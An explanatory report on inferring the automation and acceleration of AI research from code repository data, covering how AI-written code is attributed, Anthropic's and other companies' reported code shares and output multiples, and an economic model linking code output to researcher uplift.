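# Measuring the automation of AI research and development from code repository data

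## What repositories record and what forecasters want to know

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) use their own models to help build the next ones. Forecasters want to know how far this has gone, because a model that speeds up AI research also brings forward its own successor. Outsiders cannot watch the work, and the evidence they quote most often comes from code repositories, which store a software project's code and the history of changes to it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

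Such figures are easy to produce because the software programmers use every day already logs the raw data. But they measure code, and the forecasters who quote them want to know about research.

### Commits, reviews and merges

A version-control system records changes to a set of files. A programmer can use it to return a project to an earlier state, compare two states, or find out who introduced a fault and when, according to Git's *About Version Control*. Git is the system most software projects use.

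Git records work in commits, which are sets of changes that a programmer saves together. Each commit carries an identifier, the author's name and e-mail address, a date and a short message. Git can also list the files that a commit touched and count the lines it added and removed. Git's *Viewing the Commit History* gives an example project with three commits. The first adds 54 lines across three files. The second deletes an unnecessary five-line test. The third edits the line with the version number, and Git counts an edited line as one added and one removed. By added lines, the commits score 54, 0 and 1, although deleting the test may have helped the project more than changing the version number.

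Git records both the author, who wrote a change, and the committer, who last applied it. Neither field has a place to mark whether a person or an AI agent produced the lines. Any figure for the AI share of code therefore depends on attribution, which means deciding for each line or commit whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Teams seldom let programmers change the shared code directly. On GitHub, the largest hosting service, a programmer works on a separate line of development called a branch and then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the main code. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the usual process, in which colleagues comment on particular lines, automated tests run, the author revises, and someone merges the proposal once it has passed the required reviews and checks. The hosting service therefore stores reviewers' comments and a timeline of the discussion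 in addition to Git's own data. Anthropic's figures count the code merged at the end of this process.

### What never reaches the record

Even the programming history in a repository may have been edited. In *The Promises and Perils of Mining Git* (2009), Bird, Rigby and colleagues warned researchers that a repository's owner can reorder commits, delete them or squash several into one, often to tidy up a branch before sharing it. Sun, Randrianaina and colleagues, in *Recovering Revisions of Pull Requests with Altered History* (2026), examined 935,011 pull requests that 1,445 active GitHub projects received over six months of 2025, and found that authors had overwritten earlier commits in 26% of them. The research group Epoch AI has mined OpenAI's public repository for its coding agent Codex for signs that engineers work faster. It notes that the repository is squash-merged, so each accepted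 pull request appears as a single commit, without the false starts that came before. Bird and colleagues saw a partial remedy in programmers' personal copies of a repository, which can preserve experimental work that never enters the stable code. A company could search those copies, but outsiders usually can't.

The gap is larger for AI research, where the product is a trained model or a finding and code is only one input. *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (2024), a survey of how teams build and run machine-learning systems, points out that the same version-controlled code and data can yield models of different quality across runs. Teams therefore log their runs in separate experiment-tracking tools. A researcher who changes one number in a settings file may start weeks of training on thousands of chips, but the repository will show only one line added and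 one removed. It won't include the reasons for choosing that run, the result, or the argument about what the result meant unless somebody writes them into a file.

### The work of AI research

How much repository data misses depends on how AI researchers spend their time. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers and engineers about this. Their answers fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments (including writing and debugging the code), running them, analysing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work. The areas form a loop, in which a bug or an odd result sends the researcher back to creating hypotheses. Six of the eight stressed that planning is extremely important, though it seemed to take little dedicated time. All eight said engineering and debugging can be time-consuming. One participant tracked training jobs in a painstakingly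 kept spreadsheet, and a count of merged code would not include that kind of record. The interviews describe the job as it was before today's coding agents.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, use nearly the same stages and ask what AI contributes to each. Agents write and debug experiment code, generate training data, draw plots and spot patterns across runs. Chan and colleagues found little data on whether AI helps to monitor and rescue large training runs. They also cite an early experiment on the ideas stage, in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

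*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reduces the stages to two roles. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprises and divide up computing power. Research engineers write code, monitor runs, fix bugs and assemble datasets. Real jobs mix the two, but the distinction is useful here because repository data covers much of the engineer's work and very little of the scientist's.

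### Automation and acceleration

Automation is the share of the work that AI does, and acceleration is how much faster the work goes as a result. Either can be high while the other is low, though people often conflate them. An agent may write all the code for an experiment but save no time if the researcher spends the freed hours checking it. Another researcher may type every line by hand and still finish in half the time because a model found a bug that would have delayed the work by a week.

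The field's definitions don't help much here because they differ on whether automation must accelerate progress. Chan and colleagues use "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI to carry out parts of the research process, whether or not it speeds up the research. Toner and colleagues use it for any use of AI that accelerates progress. On the narrower definitions above, the AI code share measures the automation of only one kind of work. Code merged per engineer tracks how fast lines of code are merged, not how fast research progresses, although it looks more like a measure of acceleration.

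It also matters at which level we measure acceleration. The essay *Four views of AI automation* distinguishes four: the model, the researcher, the AI company and the economy. It argues for the company, because a company can turn its own productivity gains directly into further gains by training models to work on whatever is slowing its researchers down. Code per engineer measures individuals, so estimating the company's acceleration from it requires further inference.

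### From lines of code to the pace of progress

That inference has three links:

1. People merge M times as much code as they did before coding agents (the code output multiple), so an hour of coding now yields b times as much code (the coding speedup).
2. An hour of coding yields b times as much code, so each researcher gets U times as much research done (the researcher uplift).
3. Each researcher gets U times as much done, so the company's models improve faster (the pace of AI progress).

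Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has worked through this chain for Anthropic's eightfold figure. For the first link, his note gives M = b × (coding hours now / coding hours before). If engineers merge eight times as much code in the same number of hours, b is 8. If they have doubled their coding hours, b is only 4, and if they have halved them, it is 16. Repositories don't record those hours. The amount a line of code does can also vary. If AI writes two lines where a person would have written one (a verbosity factor of 2), an eightfold rise in lines is a fourfold rise in what the code does. The average also depends on who counts as a contributor.

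Whether faster coding leads to more research depends on what the extra code is for. When code takes less effort to write, people write things that were not worth writing before. A person can quickly finish additional tasks that AI happens to do well and still produce little that the team wanted, so METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a survey of AI use at work.

Coding is also only part of the job. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the part of a process that does not speed up limits the speedup of the whole. Suppose a project needs eight hours of coding and two of thinking. If AI makes the coding instantaneous and leaves the thinking unchanged, the project still takes two hours, so faster coding can make it at most five times faster. In general, if work that took a share p of the original time goes s times faster, the whole goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster.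 If coding goes eight times faster, the ten-hour project takes three hours, which is 3.3 times faster. If coding had filled only half of the ten hours, the same eightfold speedup would make the project 1.8 times faster, and the limit would be 2.

The 80% in this example is a share of working time, so Anthropic's 80%, which is a share of merged lines, cannot be used as the value of p.

Amdahl's law assumes that each project needs coding and thinking in a fixed ratio. Researchers may be able to change that ratio, for instance by running five quick experiments instead of one carefully planned one. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is low, each kind of work is a bottleneck for the other, and Amdahl's law is the case in which σ is zero. Kwa points out that under a fixed ratio, code output could grow no faster than research as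 a whole, so where coding once took half the time, it could at most double. If the eightfold count is sound, researchers have changed the ratio and now produce far more code for each unit of everything else, though the count doesn't measure how much the additional code is worth.

Still, there is evidence of bottlenecks. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that gains from AI coding tools shrank on the way to released software, and estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort. Their data come from general software development, which produces apps rather than research results.

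Finally, the pace of AI research depends on computing power as well as labour, because experiments use both. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold acceleration of research labour as a benefit equal to having a company's employees run five times faster, and adds that this need not make AI research five times faster. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of AI research and development grows with labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. If those estimated exponents are right, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace without more computing power.

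### Why forecasts need the measurement

Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system's ability to design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Chan and colleagues describe the loop that people worry about, and that some hope for: AI systems make software improvements that lead to more capable AI systems, which make further improvements. Anyone who models this loop has to estimate how much today's AI speeds up AI research and how fast that contribution grows as AI systems improve. Small differences in those estimates compound each time the loop repeats.

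Participants in a July 2025 workshop reported by Toner and colleagues disagreed about where automating AI research leads. In one scenario, a productivity gain of perhaps 20% grows to tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold, as AI takes over more of the work. In another, AI takes over just as much, but each further improvement requires more than the automated research can supply, so capabilities level off. Some participants expected the tasks AI can't do to limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law. Others thought progress might be very rapid but still require new kinds of human contribution. A rising share of AI-written code is consistent with the early years of all four scenarios. Toner and colleagues acknowledge that new data may not settle the dispute, since each camp can explain away results it didn't expect. They still call for more systematic evidence from inside companies,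 where almost everything known so far comes from patchy, voluntary disclosure.

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, cannot supply the missing information. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model a real codebase and a real bug report and checks whether the model's fix passes the project's own tests. A high score shows that the model can fix such bugs, but not how many of them engineers hand over to it, how long they spend checking its fixes, or whether bugs were holding up the research. Anthropic writes that public benchmarks "can't reveal" how much AI speeds up AI development. According to Toner and colleagues, benchmarks give early warning because a capability exists before people adopt it, while company records arrive later but reflect real use.

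Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) argues that forecasters extend trends in whatever is easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of the tasks that models can complete, when they want to know how close AI is to doing AI research. Counts of merged code improve on benchmarks because they come from inside the companies, but they too are popular partly because they are easy to get. Chan and colleagues propose that companies and outside groups track 14 metrics together, so that each makes up for the weaknesses of the others.

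People disagree about how useful the code figures are. Kwa argues that, under standard economic models, the size of the rise in Anthropic's code output means its researchers probably get more than twice as much done as they would without coding agents. Sceptics reply that the counts are misleading because AI easily inflates the number of lines, which is only loosely related to the code's value. Others want companies to stop relying on code data and instead rate how much of each research task AI performs, using Epoch AI's task list as a model.

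## How code is attributed to AI, and what companies have reported

To report an AI code share, a company has to decide which lines an AI wrote. To report a code output multiple, it has to decide whose code to count and how many people to divide it by. These choices can change the figures a lot, and companies tend to explain them in a footnote or not at all.

Git doesn't record which lines were written by AI, so that information has to come from a label the coding tool adds, the tool's logs, or the text of the code.

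### Labels on commits

Some coding agents label their commits. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a line to the commit message naming Claude as co-author, unless the user has turned this off. Other agents commit from their own accounts, so their names appear in Git's author field. Searching for these labels and adding up the lines in the matching commits is the easiest way for outsiders to attribute code to AI, because anyone who can read a repository can do it.

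An AI label covers a whole commit. Suppose a programmer writes 200 lines by hand, asks an agent for 20 lines of tests, and lets the agent commit everything together. Counting labelled lines would attribute all 220 to the AI. Squash-merging makes this worse, because it can turn nine commits by people and one by an agent into a single commit with an AI label, or with no label if whoever merges them tidies up the message first.

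Missing labels are probably the bigger problem. Users can switch labels off, delete them, or have the agent edit the files and then make the commit themselves. Code copied from a chat window has no label. The error also changes over time. If a toolmaker changes its default setting, or a company tells staff to keep commit messages short, the measured share will change even if nobody works differently. A count of labels is best treated as a minimum for how many commits AI had some part in, and it is a poor estimate of how many lines AI wrote.

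### Tool logs matched to merged lines

A company can attribute code more accurately with telemetry from its own tools. An editor can log each suggestion that a programmer accepts, and an agent can log the file, text and time of every edit it makes. When someone merges a pull request, the company compares the added lines with the logged text and counts matching lines as AI-written. The rest are unattributed, though AI may have written some of them.

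Lines that an agent wrote and a person then changed are hard to attribute. If the company requires exact matches, it stops counting a line as the agent's as soon as someone renames a variable in it or an automatic formatter re-indents the file. If it accepts similar lines, it keeps counting those but also counts some that a person wrote independently. Under either rule, many short lines will match something in the log by accident, because a large codebase has thousands of lines consisting only of a closing bracket or a bare return statement.

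Moving code also causes errors. If an agent moves a 300-line function to another file, its log contains 300 lines of new text and Git counts 300 lines added, so the function is attributed to AI even if a person wrote it years ago. AI-written lines can also go unattributed when an agent changes files by running a script instead of using its editing tool, or when a researcher uses a product whose logs the company doesn't collect.

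It can be hard to tell from a log whether a person or an agent typed a message. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff generated in January 2026, and some of the messages that look human-typed may have come from an agent. A spot check of 100 found no obvious mistakes. If those 100 were a random sample, the error rate is probably below about 3%, which is good enough for most purposes. Attribution is harder for a whole company using several tools than for seven people using one.

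### Classifiers that work from the text

The third method uses a statistical classifier to tell AI-written code from human-written code, and needs neither labels nor logs. A researcher trains the classifier on code that people certainly wrote, for instance because it predates capable AI models, and on code that AI models wrote for similar tasks. Useful clues include variable names, the number and style of comments, and how predictable each word is from the words before it. The classifier then gives a probability that AI wrote a new piece of code, and the researcher chooses the cut-off above which code counts as AI-written.

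The resulting share needs correcting for two kinds of mistake. Call the true AI share s, the fraction of AI code that the classifier catches t, and the fraction of human code that it wrongly flags f. Then

measured share = s × t + (1 − s) × f.

A hypothetical classifier correctly flags 85% of AI-written code (t) and wrongly flags 10% of human-written code (f). When AI writes 5% of the code, the measured share is about 14%, and more than two-thirds of that is false alarms. When AI writes 90%, the measured share is about 78%. The uncorrected figures are therefore too high early on and too low later, so they understate the increase in between.

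A researcher who knows t and f can undo this with s = (measured share − f) / (t − f). But t changes whenever a new model writes in a different style. Suppose the classifier now catches only 70% of AI code and the researcher hasn't noticed. With a true share of 90%, the measured share drops to 64% and the corrected share to 72%, as though people had gone back to writing code by hand. Classifiers also do badly on short snippets, code that a person has edited, and files that a formatter has made uniform. A company with good logs has little reason to use a classifier, but outsiders studying unlabelled code may have no alternative.

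### From attributed lines to a share

Even with perfect attribution, a company has to decide how to treat lines that neither a person nor an AI model wrote. Ordinary software generates many of these, such as lists of the exact package versions a project needs, or code based on a description of a database.

Suppose a company merges 10,000 lines of code in a month and its system labels 8,000 of them as AI-written, so it reports an AI code share of 80%. Of the 2,000 unlabeled lines, AI wrote 500, ordinary software generated 1,000, and people wrote only 500, or a quarter. If the company excluded the lines generated by ordinary software and counted the unlabeled AI lines, the AI share would be 8,500 of 9,000 lines, or 94%.

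Anthropic calls its own figure of more than 80% conservative because its attribution pipeline has gaps and because the lines not credited to Claude include auto-generated code. Both points are valid, but other errors inflate the figure. In the example, suppose 1,300 of the 8,000 labelled lines were human work that an agent had moved or that shared a commit with AI code. AI would then have written 7,200 of the 9,000 authored lines, which is the reported 80%. Anthropic does not explain how its pipeline decides who wrote a line or how often it credits Claude with human work, so outsiders can't tell whether the two kinds of error cancel out.

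### Anthropic's AI code share

Anthropic reports that Claude's share of its merged code was in the low single digits, in percent, before Claude Code launched as a research preview in February 2025, and over 80% by May 2026. The May figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code.

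That difference had already caused an argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said it was "absolutely true" that AI was writing 90% of the company's code. In October 2025 Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed this. It suggested that a minority of teams had reached such levels, but estimated the average for merged lines across the company at more like 50%. Counting all code that was at all useful, including scripts run once and thrown away, would bring the share closer to 90%. This was an outsider's estimate, but it shows how much the answer can depend on what counts as code. For AI research the broader definition may be better, since researchers write a lot of code to run a single experiment.

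In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September. According to Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, the company does not define a contribution in the filing, so it could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also does not say how much generated code reaches production without human edits.

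If Anthropic still counts production lines, the step from 80% to 90% means that the share it can't attribute to Claude fell from at most a fifth to at most a tenth in four months. If it has switched to the broader definition, Claude's share may hardly have changed, because Anthropic's leaders were already quoting 90% or more on that basis by June.

Some individuals have claimed even higher shares. Fortune (2026) reported claims in January from Boris Cherny of Anthropic and an OpenAI employee known as Roon that AI was writing 100% of the code. A company-wide count wouldn't support that, since Anthropic was still reporting "more than 80%" for May, but the claims may be accurate for particular people. One Anthropic employee quoted in the June post had not personally written any code for about five months.

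### Anthropic's output per person

In Anthropic's code output series, the typical person merged 2.5 times the baseline amount of code in the fourth quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The filing's figure for the third quarter is more than 45 times.

The last increase is much larger than the others. Output grew 2.3-fold between the first two of those quarters, 1.4-fold between the next two, and then at least 5.6-fold in three months. Either output really did jump over the summer or the measure changed. Anthropic's published descriptions of the measure differ in several ways, even among the three that cover the eightfold figure. The wording of the filing comes from Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), which quotes the amended version of November 2.

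| Where | What Anthropic counts | Per whom | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| June post, opening | code shipped per quarter, on average | engineer | 2021–2025 |
| June post, main text | code merged per day | "typical engineer" | 2024 |
| June post, chart | code contributed per quarter | person | not stated |
| Filing | average daily volume of code contributed to the codebase | engineer | 2024 |

Kwa gives yet another version, in which "contributors" merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024.

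The baseline does not matter much. Anthropic reports that output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025. If the flat level is 1 and 2025 averaged no more than its final-quarter level of 2.5, the average for 2021 to 2025 is at most 1.3. Eight times that is about 10 times the 2024 level, far below 45.

The change from a "typical" engineer to an average could matter much more. If "typical" means the median, a few people who run many agents at once don't affect it, but they can dominate an average. For example, if 90 of 100 engineers merge 10 times as much as in 2024 and the other 10 merge 360 times as much, the median is 10 and the average is 45. Anthropic says that agents now delegate hours of work to other agents, which makes such a spread more plausible. However, Anthropic also uses "on average" for the eightfold figure, so "typical" may just be loose wording.

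"Contributed to our codebase" may also cover more than "merged to production". If the third-quarter figure includes experimental code and the second-quarter one doesn't, some of the increase comes from counting more kinds of code. A single large project, such as using agents to translate an old system into another programming language, could also add an enormous number of lines in one quarter. More capable agents would also produce a steep rise, so the acceleration may be real. But 8 and 45 can't safely be read as a trend until Anthropic publishes figures for the months in between or confirms that it counted the same things both times.

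Montoro reports that Anthropic presents the 45-fold figure as evidence that Claude amplifies its employees' work. According to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026), the company cautions that the figure measures the volume of code, not an equal gain in engineering productivity. TecStudio still describes it in the headline as a 45-fold rise in productivity.

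The choice of unit can change a multiple even when the person, the tools and the period stay the same. Staltz (2026), in *I am 7x more productive with AI*, compared his GitHub contributions in 2017–2023, when he used almost no AI, with 49 days in June and July 2026, when he worked almost entirely through agents. His totals give these daily rates:

| Per calendar day | 2017–2023 | June–July 2026 | Multiple |
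|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 4.4 | 9.3 | 2.1 |
| Lines deleted | 266 | 994 | 3.7 |
| Lines added | 614 | 3,658 | 6.0 |
| Lines added minus lines deleted | 349 | 2,664 | 7.6 |

Staltz prefers the last measure, net lines, because features take lines of code to build and he regularly deletes code when he reorganises it. It also gives the largest multiple, since each of his commits now adds almost three times as many lines as before and he deletes 27 lines for every 100 he adds, down from 43. A company that switched from counting commits to net lines could therefore more than triple its reported multiple without anyone working differently. Seven weeks of one developer's work is weak evidence about other developers, but the same arithmetic applies to any codebase in which AI makes commits longer.

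### Who is in the denominator

Coding agents make "code per engineer" harder to interpret because they change who writes code. Product managers, designers and researchers who used to ask an engineer for a small tool can now build it themselves. Anthropic has studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, partly to find out whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. At an AI company, most staff could plausibly become code contributors.

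Suppose 100 engineers used to merge 100 lines of code a day each, or 10,000 in total. With agents, they merge 500 each, and 100 colleagues in other jobs begin to merge 100 each, so the company now merges 60,000 lines a day. Dividing all the code by the number of engineers gives 600 lines per person, a sixfold rise. Dividing it by everyone who merged code gives 300, a threefold rise. Counting only the engineers' own code gives 500, a fivefold rise. All three are legitimate ways to compute code per person, but only the last measures the change in the engineers' own output.

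Agents that work without a person in charge of each task raise a similar problem. The investor Tunguz mentions that an AI agent is now among the top three contributors to the codebase at Amplitude, a software company. A company would naturally include such an agent's code in the total but leave the agent out of the headcount, which would inflate the average per engineer. The more of these agents a company runs, the less accurately that average measures what its engineers produce. Repositories also contain duplicate identities because people commit from several e-mail addresses, so a careless count can include the same person twice.

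Staffing changes also complicate comparisons across years. New employees usually merge less while they learn the codebase, so rapid hiring can lower the average even if nobody has slowed down. The average can also rise because the company has moved staff from research to product work, where people write more code. The cleanest comparison would follow the same people over time and report them separately from newcomers, automated accounts and staff in other roles. Anthropic has not published such a breakdown. Its terms for the people it counts include "engineer" and "person", and the June post defines neither.

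### Do the share and the multiple fit together?

The two figures can at least be checked against each other. If each person merges M times as much code as in the baseline period, and AI wrote a share s of it, then M × (1 − s) is the code per person not attributed to AI, as a multiple of a person's total baseline output. This number should fall below 1 when agents take over the typing.

In the second quarter of 2026, unattributed code may have grown to as much as 8 × 20% = 1.6 times the old level. The true value could be lower because Anthropic's share is "more than 80%". The same calculation gives the following for other quarters, using Redwood Research's estimate for the missing share in late 2025.

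| Period | AI code share | Output per person | Unattributed code per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | low single digits | 1 | just under 1 |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | about 50% (outside estimate, October) | 2.5 | about 1.25 |
| Second quarter 2026 | over 80% (May) | 8 | up to 1.6 |
| Third quarter 2026 | over 90% (September) | over 45 | 4.5, if the figures are exactly 90% and 45 |

Anthropic's staff are very unlikely to type more code by hand now than in 2024, let alone four and a half times as much. Montoro reports from the filing that engineers increasingly "direct and review" instead of writing line by line. Something other than hand-typing must account for the unattributed code.

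Machine-generated files are the most obvious candidate to explain the rise in unattributed code, because they grow with the rest of the codebase. When an agent adds a new service, the project also gets new package lists and new generated code. In the 10,000-line example, 50% of the unattributed lines were machine-generated, 25% were unlabelled AI code and 25% were human. If the same shares applied in the second quarter, the 1.6 would split into 0.8 machine-generated, 0.4 unlabelled AI and 0.4 human. If a tenth of the code in 2024 was machine-generated, that part has grown eightfold, in step with everything else, while handwritten code has fallen from about 0.9 to 0.4. These proportions are invented, but they show that a rise in unattributed code is compatible with a sharp drop in handwritten code.

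The share may also be well above the stated minimum. Unattributed code would be at its old level in the second quarter if the share were 87.5%, and in the third quarter if it were 97.8%. A company with a share as high as 97.8% would probably advertise it, unless it was counting something other than lines. For example, a "contribution" might be a set of changes. If Claude wrote 90 of every 100 sets, and its sets were on average five times as long as the others, it would have written 450 of every 460 lines, or 97.8%.

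The denominator could also explain part of the excess. The share covers the whole codebase, but the multiple may describe a typical engineer, in which case multiplying them isn't strictly valid. If an average divides all the code by the number of engineers, code that staff in other roles write with tools the pipeline doesn't track would add to the unattributed lines per engineer.

The check suggests that "not attributed to Claude" is a bad proxy for "written by a person", and that it gets worse as output grows, though it doesn't expose a contradiction. Anthropic could resolve most of this uncertainty by also publishing the number of lines that people typed themselves.

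### Google, OpenAI and other companies

Other companies have published less detail. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. By June, the blog post *Lines of code got a better publicist* (2026) gave a figure of 75% for Google, in a list compiled to mock the return of a measure that the software industry had learned over decades to distrust. The same list gives OpenAI's figure as "also ~80%, apparently", a second-hand claim that should carry little weight.

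These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the companies, because "new code" at Google and lines "merged to production" at Anthropic may be different measures. A company can also count accepted autocomplete suggestions as AI-generated, by comparing the characters that programmers accept with the characters they type. A programmer who makes every decision but accepts suggested endings for most lines can then have a high AI share without ever using an agent. The trend within one company is more informative if its definition stays the same. In that case, a rise at Google from 50% to 75% within months would reflect a large change in how people there work.

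Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports over 100 million lines of enterprise code written per day. This number can't be converted into a share of code without a total, so it measures only the size of Cursor's business.

Output multiples outside the leading AI laboratories are mostly smaller. Tunguz lists a threefold increase in committed code across 30,000 developers at NVIDIA, with no increase in the bug rate. Amplitude tripled its weekly production commits. Replit, which makes software for building apps with AI, doubled its team and tripled output per engineer, so its total output must have grown about sixfold. Its review times, reversions and incidents stayed flat. Tunguz lists a multiple of 2.5 for Anthropic, the same as the company's figure for late 2025.

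The three threefold increases measure different things, so they can't be read as agreement. NVIDIA's figure is for code, Amplitude's is for commits by the whole company, and only Replit's is explicitly per engineer. In Staltz's data, commits doubled while added lines rose sixfold, so Amplitude's tripling of commits might correspond to a much larger increase in code. Tunguz is also collecting success stories to argue that people should now expect three times as much from each other, and companies whose output stayed the same don't announce it.

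### Public GitHub as a stand-in

Outsiders can search public repositories but not a laboratory's private code. Anthropic notes in its June post that GitHub had roughly one billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, on pace for about 14 billion over the year. That weekly rate is about 14 times the 2025 average of about 19 million.

This is faster than Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer over a longer period, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The GitHub figure is a total, so it grows with every new user and automated account. It also counts commits, and an agent can commit after each small step. Staltz's commits per day only doubled when he switched to agents. If he is at all typical, most of the 14-fold rise has come from new committers, or from agents working with little human involvement, rather than from established developers committing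 more often.

Other public measures describe adoption. According to Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, coding agents are now active in more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as in late 2025, and the average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week with the tool. The first figure may count a project with a little agent activity the same as one that agents wrote from scratch. Outsiders can estimate Claude Code's share of public commits by dividing the number of commits with its co-author label by the total number of commits. This estimate misses commits from users who turned the label off, and it varies from week to week with how many commits other automated accounts make.

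Even with accurate labels, public projects would differ from a laboratory's code. They include homework, abandoned experiments and personal websites, which agents can write from start to finish because nobody else depends on them. A laboratory's engineers work on large private systems for training and serving models, where a subtle mistake can waste an expensive run, so they might be slower than the public to hand work over to agents. But they also get the best models first. Anthropic's chart of code per person marks the date when its staff gained access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from the model's release, so at times its engineers have had a stronger tool than anyone on public GitHub had.

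The laboratories' own public repositories come closer. Epoch AI can follow individual contributors to OpenAI's Codex because their merged pull requests are public. But Codex is a coding agent, and the engineers who build it have strong reasons to use coding agents themselves. They may have automated much more of their coding than colleagues who train models, and the code for training models is private.

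## The view that code output shows how much researchers are sped up

The best argument for taking the code output multiple seriously comes from economics. People divide their working hours differently once AI makes coding faster, so how much code they produce depends on both how quickly they can write it and how much they think more of it is worth. Kwa models this in a July 2026 note and concludes that coding agents alone have probably made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, with a central estimate of about 2.5 times. He presents this as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

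He estimates serial researcher uplift. An uplift of 2 means that AI helps as much as making every researcher do everything twice as fast, which is usually better than having twice as many researchers.

### Three ways to measure a speedup

A worked example from METR (2026) shows why the choice of tasks matters. An engineer works eight hours a day, and each document or pull request takes an hour. Before AI, the engineer produces four of each a day. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still spends four hours on each, so they now produce four documents and eight pull requests a day.

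With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a 33% gain that METR calls the uplift on old tasks. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, a 50% gain that METR calls the uplift on new tasks. The gain in value is between the two. If the value of a day is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or by 41%.

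In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove that this order holds whenever people divide their time optimally and doing twice as much of every task doubles the value. With AI, the engineer could repeat the old day's work and have time left over, so the gain in value is at least the uplift on old tasks. Before AI, the engineer could have done a scaled-down version of the new day's work but chose something else, so the gain can't exceed the uplift on new tasks.

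Suppose Anthropic's researchers still spend half their time coding, as they used to, but now code eight times as fast. The uplift is then 1.8 on old tasks, which matches Amdahl's law, and 4.5 on new tasks. The square-root formula gives an uplift in value of 2.83. Amdahl's law gives the lowest of the three figures because it assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work.

Developers seem to take on different types of tasks when they have AI. During a study of AI's effect on their speed, some told METR (2026) that once they had agents, they attempted more of the tasks AI does well. Anthropic also reports that its staff use Claude for work they would not otherwise have done, such as exploratory tools and long-deferred cleanup.

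### The model

Kwa divides research into coding and everything else, and assumes that AI speeds up only the coding. That is pessimistic, but it isolates the effect of coding agents. Besides the code output multiple M, the coding speedup b and the elasticity σ between coding and other work, the model needs three more symbols:

- a is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI.
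- h is the share they spend coding now, which has to include directing agents and reviewing their code.
- N is the output of other work per person, relative to before.

A production function says how much value a combination of inputs yields. Kwa uses the standard form in which σ stays the same however much of each input people use. With quantities measured relative to their old levels, researcher uplift is

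U = (a × M^ρ + (1 − a) × N^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Coding time has changed by a factor of h/a and each hour yields b times as much, so M = b × h/a. Other work goes no faster, so N = (1 − h)/(1 − a). The model then assumes that researchers choose the h that makes U as large as possible. At that point the last hour of coding adds exactly as much value as the last hour of anything else, which gives

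h/(1 − h) = a/(1 − a) × b^(σ−1).

If σ is above 1, faster coding draws people into coding more. If it is below 1, they use the time they save for other work. If it is exactly 1, they divide their time as before. Putting this h back into the earlier equations gives the two results that matter:

U = (a × b^(σ−1) + 1 − a)^(1/(σ−1))

M = b^σ × U^(1−σ)

The first formula divides by zero at σ = 1, but it approaches U = b^a as σ approaches 1. Since M equals b in that case, U = M^a. Economists call this the Cobb-Douglas case, and METR's square-root example is this case with a = 0.5.

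Anthropic has published M but not b, σ or a, but for any choice of a and σ, the second equation gives b and the first then gives U. Kwa sets a to 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked considered reasonable. With M = 8 and σ = 1, U is then the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

### Why σ hardly matters when M is 8

Nobody knows σ for AI research. The attraction of Kwa's result is that, at M = 8, it makes little difference. These are his figures for a = 0.5:

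| σ | Implied coding speedup (b) | Time now spent coding (h) | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

When σ is low, more code is of little use without more of everything else, so researchers spend less time coding and more on other work. To produce eight times as much code in less time, they must have become enormously faster at coding. When σ is high, researchers put almost all their time into coding, so a much smaller coding speedup explains the same eightfold increase in code. Either way, U stays fairly close to 2.83.

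If b were known instead of M, the estimate would vary much more with σ. With b = 8, U is 2.2 at σ = 0.5 and 4.5 at σ = 2. Kwa therefore argues that total code output is a better guide to uplift than coding speed, because it also reflects how researchers chose to use their time.

The stability is partly luck. For σ near 1,

ln U ≈ a × ln M + a × (1 − a) × ln M × ((ln M)/2 − 1) × (σ − 1).

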